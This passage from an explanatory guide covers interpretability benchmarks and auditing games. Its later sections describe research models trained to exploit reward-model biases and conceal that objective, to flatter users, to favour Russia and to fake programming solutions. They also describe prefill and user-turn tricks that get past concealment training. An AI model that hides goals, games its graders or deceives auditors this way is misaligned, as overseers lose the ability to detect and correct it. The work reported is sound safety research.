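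Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available kind of data can determine its value. For example, if a scale only shows the combined weight of two suitcases, no number of weighings will reveal the weight of either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to explanations of networks, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed standard. Méloux also led the dead salmon study, which lists non-identifiability among its four kinds of failure.

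The researchers chose networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which takes two inputs of 0 or 1 and returns 1 if exactly one of them is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check separately for "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and return 1 if either holds.

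They searched for explanations in two ways. The first started from circuits. They removed every possible combination of neurons and connections and kept the networks that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each remaining neuron as a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, about 45,500 explanations in total.

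They also started from algorithms, just two ways of computing XOR, and looked for groups of neurons that could hold the intermediate results. They tested each match with interchange intervention, the kind of patching that the inventors of DAS use to judge a direction. They found 159 ways of matching an algorithm to the network that passed perfectly, and these included matches to both algorithms.

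As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and the neurons, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. If anything, these counts are too low, because the researchers skipped the larger circuits to keep the search manageable.

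### What the count means

Many of the network's 45,000 valid explanations overlap heavily, and two may differ by one connection or by the label on one neuron, so the network isn't doing 45,000 different things. The count is the number of explanations that pass the tests. It is high partly because XOR has only four possible inputs, so a neuron's activations put few constraints on what it might be computing.

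But some of the disagreement is substantial, and redundancy is one likely source of it. If two neurons both detect that at least one input is 1, a circuit containing either of them can pass the test, because the test deletes everything outside the circuit without checking what the deleted parts did. Both neurons contribute in the intact network, so a researcher who reports either circuit alone leaves out half the mechanism.

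Choosing the simplest explanation may not leave only one, because several can be equally simple. Méloux and colleagues also ask why one extra neuron should be enough to rule out a different algorithm. They suggest stricter tests that require an explanation to account for the whole network and justify whatever it leaves out. A compact proof wouldn't help much with XOR, because trying all four inputs already takes about as little computation as any check could.

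It is unclear how far this applies to language models. The researchers also trained networks to compute up to four logical functions at once, and found fewer explanations as they added functions. A network with more to do may have less spare capacity for redundant parts. Language models do far more things than these networks, but they are also far larger, and the researchers found more explanations in larger networks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, a search of just the last few layers found 3,209 valid circuits. Méloux and colleagues concede that their results may not carry over to large models, but they want anyone who believes the problem disappears there to explain why.

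### Whether one explanation is needed

One reply is that having several explanations is fine. Physicists can describe a planet's motion in terms of forces or energy, and use whichever makes the calculation easier. Researchers could do the same with two explanations of a network if both let them predict and control its behavior. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously. They think it also settles the argument over subspace patching, since a direction that reliably changes the answer is useful whether or not the network normally relies on it.

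This works when the explanations make the same predictions about everything the researcher wants to do. The physicists' descriptions predict the same result for every experiment, but explanations based on two different circuits can match on every ordinary input and still predict different results when someone changes the network. Suppose a developer wants to remove a model's ability to give instructions for making a weapon, and either of two circuits can produce them alone. An explanation that names only one circuit may predict the model's answers perfectly, but if the developer deletes that circuit, the model can still give the instructions.

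How much uniqueness matters therefore depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who only wants to predict a network's answers can accept any explanation that predicts them well on new inputs. Someone who wants to remove an ability needs to find every part that can produce it. Someone who claims to have found the network's algorithm has to rule out the alternatives.

A beginner who has followed Nanda's advice to list rival explanations should therefore also look for an experiment for which those explanations predict different results. Stander and colleagues did this when they compared cosets with matrices, but their interventions didn't test whether a third method would give the same results. A beginner studying a trained network has no known answer to check for an explanation she missed, unless someone built the network around a circuit chosen in advance.

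## Models with a known answer: from a microprocessor to InterpBench

Researchers can check a method by using it on something they already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested methods that neuroscientists use on brains by applying them to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Engineers know what every part of this chip does, so Jonas and Kording could tell when a method had misled them.

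### The Donkey Kong transistor

An earlier project had dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 main transistors connect. Jonas and Kording used a simulation of the chip that could start three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record and change every transistor, as interpretability researchers can with the parts of a neural network.

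In one experiment, they disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on. They counted a game as broken if it never drew its first frame.

| Games that failed | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly off.)

Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might conclude that a few of those 186 transistors were specialised for Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call that conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two binary digits, which any program can use. If only one of the three games needs a certain operation while it starts up, the transistors for that operation will seem specialised for that game.

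The experiment could also be misleading about the 1,565 transistors that seemed to do nothing. It covered only the start of three games, and forcing a transistor on has no effect if it would have been on anyway.

Ablation in a language model has the same weakness. If ablating an attention head ruins performance on the John and Mary task, the head matters for that task, but its function may be much more general. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned more from their experiment if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. A beginner can do something similar by ablating the head on several tasks that share only the step she thinks it performs.

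Their other methods also found patterns that were real but unhelpful. Some transistors switched on more or less often depending on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, and a neuroscientist might have called them brightness detectors. The researchers knew that the five they displayed had no direct connection with brightness, and suspected that the transistors' activity and the brightness both changed with the stage of the game. A method for inferring which regions influence which correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another method, which summarised all the activity in six patterns, detected the chip's clock. None of these results came close to explaining how a processor fetches, decodes and carries out an instruction, which electrical engineering students learn.

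Jonas and Kording recommend trying methods on systems like this microprocessor before relying on them. They also warn against generalising too freely from a chip to a brain, and the same caution applies to neural networks, which nobody designed part by part. Although they knew the right answer, they didn't score the methods against it either, but judged for themselves how far each one fell short.

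### Two hidden rules

In February 2023, Stephen Casper set two puzzles with more definite targets. He made up two rules for labelling data, trained a small network on each, and published the networks but not the rules. Contestants had to recover each rule and explain how the network worked. He and Neel Nanda offered to donate $750 to charity for the first solution to each puzzle.

Casper explains in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that he worried researchers mostly studied models and tasks that suited their methods, so he didn't let contestants choose the problem.

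The first network sorted MNIST images, small pictures of handwritten digits, into two classes. It got 95.58% of new images right. Casper gave several hints, including a picture of a handwritten 1 and the fact that one sentence could describe the rule.

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved it. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn (2023), in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, describe roughly these steps.

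1. They recorded the 200 neurons just before the output and plotted each image along the two directions in which the activations varied most. The points formed a V. Images in class 0 were at the corner, and images in class 1 were along the two arms.
2. They generated pictures that strongly activated each neuron. Most of the important neurons responded either to something like a 1 or to something like its photographic negative.
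3. They put the hint picture on the plot, and it landed at the far end of one arm. After a false start they tried its negative, which matched the other arm.
4. They tried different measures of similarity until one separated the classes cleanly.

Their rule puts an image in class 1 if it is very similar to the hint picture or to its negative, and in class 0 otherwise. The rule matched the network's classification on 96.2% of images.

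Casper's own rule used a different measure. He added up the differences in brightness between each pixel of an image and the same pixel of the hint picture, and assigned class 1 if the total was small or large and class 0 if it was in between. The two rules are nearly the same. Let x be the brightness of a pixel in the image and c its brightness in the hint picture, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's score is

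score = sum over pixels of x × (c − 0.5)

If every pixel of the hint picture were pure black or pure white, then

Casper's total = number of white pixels in the hint picture − 2 × score

A middling score would then always mean a middling total. The real picture has some grey pixels, so the match isn't exact.

The two researchers then tested their account. They had identified 48 neurons that detected the 1, 31 that detected the negative, and 121 that did nothing useful. When they ablated the detectors by setting them to zero, the network put almost every image in class 1. The detectors for the negative have activations below zero when they detect nothing, so setting them to zero partly switched them on. When the researchers used each neuron's lowest value instead, the results matched their account. For images resembling the negative, removing its 31 detectors reduced accuracy to that of a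 coin toss, and removing the other 48 made little difference. Causal scrubbing, Redwood's test of swapping activations that should be interchangeable, left 93–94% of the network's labels unchanged.

Casper calls this a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. He regrets the picture hint, because it let one person find the rule by playing with the network, without any interpretability. He is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have found the rule without the hint.

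### Why the second solution has an asterisk

The second network was a one-layer transformer that received two numbers, x and y, each from 0 to 112. Casper's rule for labelling each pair uses a running total, z, which starts at zero.

1. Add 3 to z if x² < 200√y.
2. Subtract 2 if y² < 600√x.
3. Round x^1.5 down, take the remainder after dividing by 8, subtract 5, and add the result to z.
4. If y < 133 − x and z is below −3, add 5.5.
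5. The label is 0 if z is negative and 1 otherwise.

When x is 30, for example, the label is 0 for every y up to 20 and 1 for every y from 21 up. The network got 98.6% of all pairs right.

In their second *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* post, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn conclude that the network hadn't learned these steps. They fixed the attention, which normally varies with the input, at its average, and the network still gave the same answer 92.9% of the time. In this simplified version, each value of x and each value of y contributes two learned numbers. The network adds the two first numbers together and the two second numbers together, and answers 1 if both sums are above their thresholds. These numbers contain a compressed record of which pairs get which label, and the network labels pairs it hasn't seen based on similar ones.

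Performance stayed at about 94% under causal scrubbing. The researchers argued that nobody could feasibly recover Casper's rule from the network, because the rule wasn't in it.

Casper accepted this as a solution with a reservation, since he had asked for the rule. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn don't see the missing rule as a failure, because they wanted to know what the network was doing. Casper agrees that it isn't a failure of interpretability in general, but he thinks it weakens the hope some people have of learning new science by studying what a model has learned. If networks mostly fill in gaps between examples instead of finding compact rules, even a perfect explanation may contain little that is useful elsewhere. One small network can't show how common this is, but it does show that someone can know the rule behind the training data without knowing what the network learned.

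A few months later, a newcomer offered a rival explanation in *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*. It treats each value of x as a row of labels, which stay at 0, stay at 1, or change once or twice as y increases. According to this explanation, the network learns each row's pattern and roughly where the labels change. Four of the network's 1,024 hidden neurons were enough to match its answers 98.7% of the time, but the newcomer hand-picked them. Someone would have to try other groups of four to know how surprising that match is.

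The newcomer also found that attention mattered more than the first solution implied. Two of the eight attention heads seemed to carry information about y. With those two working normally and the other six fixed at their averages, the network gave its usual answer 98.9% of the time, compared with 92.9% when all eight were fixed.

Causal scrubbing couldn't have caught this, because Heimersheim and Hobbhahn applied it only to the steps after attention. The newcomer suspects that the earlier solution was at least partly wrong, but isn't certain of the new one either, and says "There's no solution manual for MI". The two explanations may be partly compatible, since the network could learn a pattern for each row and still find the changes by interpolation. Casper's rule can't show whether either explanation is right, because it specifies the correct labels but not how a network produces them.

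### What a puzzle teaches a novice

Puzzles help beginners because someone already knows the answer, unlike in most interpretability projects. The newcomer had also tried the image classifier, and thought that one class might consist of images slanting slightly from top left to bottom right. A few lines of Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's summary were enough to show that this was wrong, but a beginner on an ordinary project could hold such an idea for months.

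Puzzles also show how long the work takes. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, who call themselves somewhat experienced, needed about 24 working hours for each basic solution and a few more days for tests and writing. Several other people told Casper that they had got stuck. The newcomer first spent a few days on the transformer without making progress, and later spent about a month on it.

Published solutions leave out most of the trial and error. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn omitted their failed approaches, which for the transformer included studying its attention patterns, patching, and ablating neurons. A reader could think they had found the right approach immediately. A beginner will therefore learn more by attempting a puzzle before reading the solution, and by recording what she tried.

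Alejandro Acelas designed three similar challenges for learners, in which a program scores each submission on held-out data. He points out that many other ways of learning the subject lack a concrete objective that people can use to judge whether they have discovered something. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* offers small trained networks to reverse-engineer, such as one that counts the distinct symbols in a list of ten. The lab released a puzzle every month until a summer break in 2026 and planned to resume in September.

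An automatic score for the rule is a weak test because people can sometimes guess the rule from the network's answers. A beginner practising interpretability should also predict what will happen when she ablates or patches particular parts, because these predictions can fail even if she has guessed the rule correctly.

Casper wants future challenges to use more realistic models. A reader of his retrospective defended toy problems because they need few resources, are open to more people, and let researchers work on one difficulty at a time. The reader is probably right about training beginners, but success on a toy problem is weak evidence that a method will work on a large language model.

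### Building the mechanism into the network

To grade an explanation of how a network works, researchers need a network whose mechanism they already know. Tracr, a compiler that David Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, makes such networks by turning programs into transformer weights. Users write the programs in RASP, a small language of operations that transformers can carry out.

One such program computes, at each position in a text, the fraction of symbols so far that are "x". For "x a x b" the answers are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2. The compiled network can mark every "x" with a 1 and everything else with a 0 in one layer, then average the marks with an attention head. Researchers already know which head does this because the compiler put the averaging there.

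But compiled networks are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and their features don't overlap. A method could do well on them just by finding the parts that aren't zero.

In *INTERPBENCH*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore trained ordinary-looking networks to follow the same programs. They started from interchange intervention training, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2022. The researcher decides in advance which part of the network should hold each intermediate value in the program. During training, she takes a value from a run on one input and inserts it into a run on another, both in the program and in the matching part of the network. Training penalizes the network if its output then differs from the program's.

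This is the patching that other researchers use to test an explanation, turned into a training objective. In symbols, the penalty for a base input b and a source input s is

difference between program(b, with value V from s) and network(b, with the part for V from s)

The penalty can be zero even if the network also uses other parts. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the network adds up three components:

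A = 3x + 2, B = x, C = −x

Only A belongs to the intended circuit. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, replacing A gives 17 + 1 − 1 = 17, as the program requires, so the network passes. But replacing B gives 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, although the right answer for the base input is 5. B and C normally cancel, but replacing just one of them can change the output. Ordinary interchange intervention training never replaces either, so it doesn't detect this effect.

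The strict version adds a second penalty, which applies if the network's output changes when parts outside the circuit are replaced. A third penalises wrong answers when nothing is replaced. Gupta and colleagues trained the main networks until they passed every such test on separate validation data. Parts outside the intended circuit often affected the output in networks trained without the second penalty, but had almost no effect in networks trained with it.

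InterpBench contains 86 of these networks. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the underlying programs, and 59 came from an existing collection. The remaining network implements a simplified version of the John and Mary circuit. Training usually took one to eight hours on a single graphics processor, so a beginner with modest resources could make her own.

### How the circuit-finding methods scored

Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the networks to compare methods that search for circuits automatically. Each method ranks the connections between a network's components by how likely they are to belong to the circuit. A method's score is the chance that it ranks a random connection in the true circuit above a random one outside it, so guessing would score 0.5.

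| Method | How it judges connections or components | Compared with ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Replaces the signal on one connection at a time and drops the connection if little changes | – |
| Edge attribution patching | Estimates every connection's effect at once from gradients, which measure the effect of tiny changes | Worse |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | Averages several such estimates | No significant difference |
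| Subnetwork probing | Learns by training which components it can switch off | Worse |
| Edgewise subnetwork probing | Does the same for connections | Worse |

In an earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits people had found by hand, ACDC and subnetwork probing performed about equally well. On InterpBench, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). The effect size was 0.742, so a randomly chosen ACDC score would beat a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time.

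Gupta and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients are as good as ACDC for these tasks. That is too strong, since a test on 16 networks can easily miss a modest difference. On one network, though, every method except plain edge attribution patching beat ACDC, and the researchers don't know why.

According to Gupta and colleagues, the weaker methods may have done badly because they rely on gradients, which were very small in these networks. The researchers may have caused this by training the networks until they passed every intervention test. They call the benchmark a worst-case test, and expect that a method that can't find circuits here won't give faithful results on leading language models. But a method could fail here because of the small gradients and still work on a network with normal ones.

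The known answer also depends on the kind of intervention. Replacing parts outside the circuit with their averages had almost no effect, but setting them to zero (zero ablation) sometimes changed the outputs. In one network, half of these parts changed at least 75% of the outputs when set to zero. The strict penalty allows this because it only rules out contributions that vary with the input. If a part outside the circuit always outputs 7 and later layers depend on that 7, swapping its output between inputs changes nothing, but setting it to zero does. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be "entirely true", but add that many researchers already consider zero ablation unreliable. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had a similar problem with their image classifier.

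### MIB and ordinary language models

InterpBench's networks are tiny, and each performs only one task. Because they would have too few features to find, Gupta and colleagues didn't use them to test sparse autoencoders. Korznikov and colleagues later avoided this problem by using artificial activations made from thousands of known features.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or *MIB* (2025), works mostly with ordinary language models instead. One track tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for finding where a model holds a particular variable, such as whether a sum carries a one. Each track uses four tasks. These include the John and Mary task and arithmetic, because researchers have studied them extensively, as well as multiple-choice questions and a set of school science questions, to cover tasks that had received less study. *MIB* warns that if everyone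 studies the same tasks, methods may improve only on those tasks.

On the second track, methods that learn from labelled examples found better features than the alternatives. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the individual numbers in the model's activations. *MIB* presents these differences as evidence of real progress in the field. They are at least evidence that the benchmark can distinguish between methods, which many scores for autoencoders had failed to do. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) extended the benchmark into a public comparison that different teams could enter under the same conditions.

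MIB is more realistic than InterpBench, but its answers are less certain because most of its models were not built around a known circuit. The benchmark therefore has to score a circuit largely by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour, and Méloux and colleagues' XOR networks show that many different circuits can do that.

### Known or realistic

Zach Furman argued that interpretability lacks the benchmarks other machine learning researchers rely on. He later discussed this with a researcher who helped create InterpBench, who suggested testing methods on networks with known mechanisms. Researchers would then only need to make those networks realistic enough, instead of worrying separately about every way they could be wrong. The InterpBench researcher thought the benchmark was a step in this direction and that a better version could still lead to progress.

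Furman agreed that the work was valuable but saw a dilemma. If researchers train a network normally, they can't be sure it learned the algorithm they expected. If they force it to learn a particular algorithm, the training method or the algorithm may be unrealistic. So a higher score on InterpBench is less direct evidence of progress than a higher score on a test of a model's general knowledge, and researchers still need the usual scientific precautions.

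Both problems have already occurred. Casper trained his transformer normally on a rule he knew, and it seems to have learned something else. Gupta and colleagues forced their networks to follow known programs, and the networks ended up with unusually small gradients that may have affected the ranking of methods. Gupta's team checked for realism in two ways, but neither check would have revealed the small gradients. One of their networks had a weight distribution much closer to a normally trained network's than the compiled version did. Their networks also behaved more like normal ones when the researchers removed the parts that ACDC had rejected.

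Researchers can reduce the risk by testing a method on several kinds of network with different flaws. If it fails on all three of compiled networks, InterpBench and artificial features, the cause is probably the method. If it fails on only one, they should first find out what is unusual about that one.

Researchers can also test an explanation against a network's true loss, which they can measure without knowing the true algorithm. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does this with *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters. ARC's researchers more or less fully understand the smallest networks, but the larger ones remain unexplained. ARC treats an explanation as a way of estimating a network's average loss from its mechanism, and compares that estimate with one from running the network on sample inputs, given the same amount of computation. Like compact proofs, this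 method grades explanations only on what they imply about performance.

### Published findings as the answer key

Researchers who want to test a method on a real language model often compare its results with a published explanation. This is risky even for the best-known circuit. Gupta and colleagues measured how often replacing each component of GPT-2 small changed its answer on the John and Mary task, and found that some components outside the published circuit mattered more than some inside it. Replacing the first layer's MLP changed the answer 99.9% of the time, but Wang and colleagues hadn't studied that MLP. Earlier comparisons therefore counted it as outside the circuit, and would have scored a method lower for correctly finding it.

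In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) examined this practice. They built an AI agent from Claude Opus 4.1 to explain the components of a circuit. The agent receives a list of the components and 20 example prompts, then proposes hypotheses, tests them with experiments such as patching, and revises them. Claude then groups components that seem to do the same job. The researchers tested this system on six published circuit analyses, and GPT-5 judged which published description each explanation matched.

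The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than a simpler system in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its explanation in one step. Looking more closely, the researchers found several reasons to distrust the comparison.

Some of the published answers were doubtful. Earlier researchers had described one attention head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, as attending to the previous word. When Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. The label still has some basis, since 42% is probably far above chance in a long text and the head may behave more consistently on the original task. But the judge would have marked an agent wrong for describing the head more accurately.

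The comparison also didn't account for how each system reached its answer. The agent wrote new prompts to test its ideas, including one with a company and a client instead of two people. The simpler system couldn't do this, but it got the same credit for the same conclusion.

Claude had also memorised at least one of the answers. When the researchers asked about the John and Mary circuit without giving it any experimental results, it listed individual heads and their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit. During the analysis, Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and it mostly avoided the original paper's terms. Its explanations were also imperfect, so nobody would have suspected memorisation from the results alone. For at least one other task, Claude could guess something close to the published algorithm without running any experiments.

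To find out how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed each experimental result with a randomly shuffled version of it:

result shown = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

If Claude had used only its memory, noise would have made no difference. Performance fell sharply when α rose above 0.7, so Claude must have used the evidence. Below 0.7, it hardly changed. Claude may have recovered the real pattern through the noise, or it may have remembered what to look for.

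The researchers then tried a test that doesn't need an answer key. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely affect the model's output. A good grouping puts heads together when they are interchangeable and apart when they aren't. For each head, let a be the average effect of swapping it with others in its own group, and b the average effect of swapping it with those in the nearest other group. Then

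score = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

If a is 0.20 and b is 0.25, the score is 0.2. For the John and Mary circuit in GPT-2 small, the published groups averaged 0.21, random groups −0.28, and the agent's groups 0.03. On another task, about the colours of objects, the published groups scored only 0.02, so either the groups or the test must be fairly poor for that task.

This test can show that two heads are interchangeable but not what they do, so a good grouping with wrong labels would still pass. Part of Haklay and colleagues' evidence for the test is that it usually agrees with the published groups, which they had just called into question. They present the test as a first step and don't claim it solves all the problems they found.

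These results affect beginners who follow the common advice to start by reproducing a published finding. If a student asks an AI assistant to help her interpret the heads in the John and Mary circuit, the assistant may give her the textbook answer whatever her experiments show. She can test this by giving it shuffled results and seeing whether its explanation changes. She could also train a small network on a program she wrote, or study a model in which someone else has hidden something without telling her what it is, as researchers have done with goals in language models.

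## Auditing games: finding a goal planted in a language model

Researchers can also plant a goal, a belief or a secret in a language model and see whether other people can find it. In an auditing game, one group trains the model without revealing what it planted, and another group investigates the model as if a company were about to release it. Researchers call a model with a planted trait a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of other animals.

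The people who plant a goal don't know which components the model uses to pursue it, so an auditing game, unlike InterpBench, can't show whether a proposed circuit is correct. But it works on large chat models, and it tests whether an investigator can find the kind of trait that safety researchers worry about.

### A model that plays to its graders

Developers often finish training a chatbot with a reward model, a second network that scores its answers. If the reward model scores answers in odd ways, the chatbot can learn to exploit them. For the auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku to seek high scores and to hide that it was doing so. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training with some changes on Llama 3.3 70B, an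 open model from Meta, and released the result. Both models were trained in three stages.

1. The researchers trained the model on invented documents about 50 or so biases that reward models supposedly have. One is a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, however inappropriate. Another is a dislike of health advice that tells people to see a doctor.
2. They trained the model to exploit most of these biases in its answers, but left out five.
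3. They trained it to conceal its objective. This fitted the documents, which also claimed that reward models give extremely low scores to answers that admit to flaws in the training. A model that seeks high scores should therefore deny that it does.

The five biases left out of the second stage help show whether the model has a general objective or just a collection of habits. The Llama model was trained on text about these biases but not on exploiting them, and it exploited them anyway. A harder test put a news article about a new reward-model preference in the prompt. Over the course of training, the Haiku model became more inclined to follow such a preference when the article attributed it to a reward model than when the article attributed it to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. This gap grew by 11 percentage points. It grew only slightly in the Llama model, possibly by chance,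 so the word "goal" fits the original Haiku model better than the Llama copy.

Four teams investigated the original model without knowing its hidden objective. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later study of auditing methods.

Some of the useful methods needed no access to the model's internals. An auditor can have the model write the user's side of the conversation, or have it continue a text that describes an assistant's strange behaviour and breaks off just before giving the cause. The training in concealment applied mostly to the model's answers as an assistant, so these tricks could get round it. In the original model, writing the user's side revealed something about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and continuing the text did so in 11.4%. These rates are more useful than they look, because sampling is cheap. If the samples are independent,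 the chance of at least one revealing answer in 40 tries is

1 − (1 − 0.012)^40 ≈ 38% for the first trick

1 − (1 − 0.114)^40 ≈ 99% for the second

Neither trick worked on the Llama version, where the rates fell almost to zero. The planted objective was the same, but the methods that had worked before failed because this model had been trained in a different way to conceal it.

The original audit also used a sparse autoencoder, which the researchers had trained partly on the invented documents. For the Llama model, Sheshadri and colleagues used a ready-made one that had not been trained on them. They looked at the 20 items most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. One of these also responded both to the invented documents and to the model exploiting a bias, whether by adding a country's population in brackets or by recommending a film. This suggests that the model had connected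 these different habits. But Sheshadri and colleagues already knew the answer, and in the original Llama model the same item responded mostly to chemistry and other technical text. They say they don't know whether it would have helped a team of auditors.

### A secret word for beginners

Like Casper's puzzles, auditing games suit newcomers because the question is definite and somebody can check the answer. A newcomer also competes with people who only question the model, since the score depends only on finding the secret.

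Building a game around a hidden objective is a large project, so Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues made a smaller one based on the board game Taboo (*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, 2025). They trained 20 copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B to give hints about a secret word without saying it or confirming a correct guess. Each copy has its own word, such as "smile". The word never appears in the training conversations, so the model has to infer it from the hints. The models and code are public.

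The logit lens is one way to look for the word. A language model's last step turns its final activation into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies that step to an activation from an earlier layer, which gives the scores the model would produce if it stopped there. For the "smile" model, the probability of "smile" rose sharply around layers 30 to 37 while the model was giving hints, then disappeared before the output. Cywiński and colleagues averaged the probabilities at layer 32 over a whole response, removed every word the model had used, and guessed the highest-scoring word that remained.

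The table shows how often each method found the word in at least one of ten attempts.

| Method | Models whose word it found |
|---|---|
| Ask for the word | 0% |
| Start the model's answer with words like "My secret word is", before any hints | 15% |
| Do the same after three rounds of the game | 70% |
| Give the hints to another language model and let it guess | 95% |
| Logit lens, one guess per attempt | 35% |
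| Logit lens, five guesses per attempt | 75% |
| Sparse autoencoder, one guess per attempt | 35% |
| Sparse autoencoder, five guesses per attempt | 55% |

The logit lens seems to do slightly better than writing the start of the model's answer, but only because it gets up to 50 guesses instead of 10. With one guess per attempt, it found half as many words. Reading the hints worked best. Cywiński and colleagues give that result little weight because a model with a harmful objective wouldn't give hints about it. That is a fair point about future models, but with these models a beginner can find nearly every word without looking at any activations.

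A follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), added two other kinds of secret. Some models gave advice that assumed the user was a woman, or a man, but denied knowing the user's gender. Others obeyed an instruction written in a simple code without revealing its meaning. When the auditor asked about these secrets directly, writing the start of the model's answer or having the model write the user's turn uncovered them more than 90% of the time. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also helped, but less.

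Almost nothing worked when the Taboo models were asked direct questions. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to reveal its word without using the word internally, so there may be nothing in the activations to find. A beginner should therefore examine the activations while the model is giving hints, and should also repeat the analysis on the original Gemma, which has no secret. When the researchers did this, the information they extracted from the original model usually didn't help their auditor at all, so the method was detecting something that the training had added. The exception was the coded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode.

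### Games for AI auditors

Three wins out of four don't show which methods helped. Human auditors are few, differ in skill, and can't replay a game once they know the answer. An AI agent can replay it many times with no memory of earlier attempts, so researchers can compare how often it wins with and without a particular tool.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes such an agent, which played the game from Marks and colleagues. It found the objective in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. The rate rose to 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings. Interpretability tools and a search through the model's training data were key to winning. This is good evidence that interpretability helps in that game, but the team had used the game to develop the agent, and outside auditors usually can't search a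 company's training data.

AuditBench tests whether such results hold for a wider range of models. It has 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering every user, subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour by training models either on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker method that only showed it good answers or a stronger one that also penalised confessions.

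An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model, and usually had one extra tool. It then made ten predictions, and won if another language model judged that any of them described the hidden behaviour.

| What the agent could use besides chat | Games won |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with a second AI model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
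| Writing the user's turn, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any one of these tricks without the help | 34.5–35.0% |
| A vector meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

No interpretability tool did as well as the three assisted tricks. The five tools that used the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker method of concealment. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations with the weaker method, and they lowered the success rate by three to four percentage points on all the models with the stronger method. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little overall.

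There were exceptions. One of the easier models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent noticed this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, because items about AI governance led it to ask about policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. But two of the assisted tricks reached 15 without using the model's internals.

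A commenter on the *AuditBench* announcement had expected interpretability to do much better, because the models had learned to resist questioning but had not been trained to resist tools that read activations. But those tools lost about as much of their effectiveness as questioning did, which the commenter saw as a real setback for hopes of using interpretability in audits. Another commenter replied that the results are stronger evidence against today's tools than against the whole approach, since researchers have explored only a small part of what is possible.

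The benchmark may also underrate some of these tools. The sparse autoencoder, the logit lens and the activation oracles all read activations from the same 50 general prompts, whereas the agent could give the second AI model a hint about what to try. No interpretability tool helped to find one hidden behaviour, which was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. General prompts probably don't activate whatever produces this behaviour, just as a Taboo model's refusals don't activate the secret word.

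Agents also failed to follow up on useful evidence. For the model that faked programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder listed an item about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent saw this but kept asking ordinary coding questions. A skilled person might have done better, so the benchmark measures how well a tool works when one fairly small model uses it. This limitation also affects the simpler methods. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation, the agent never used it.

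### Confessions to things that aren't there

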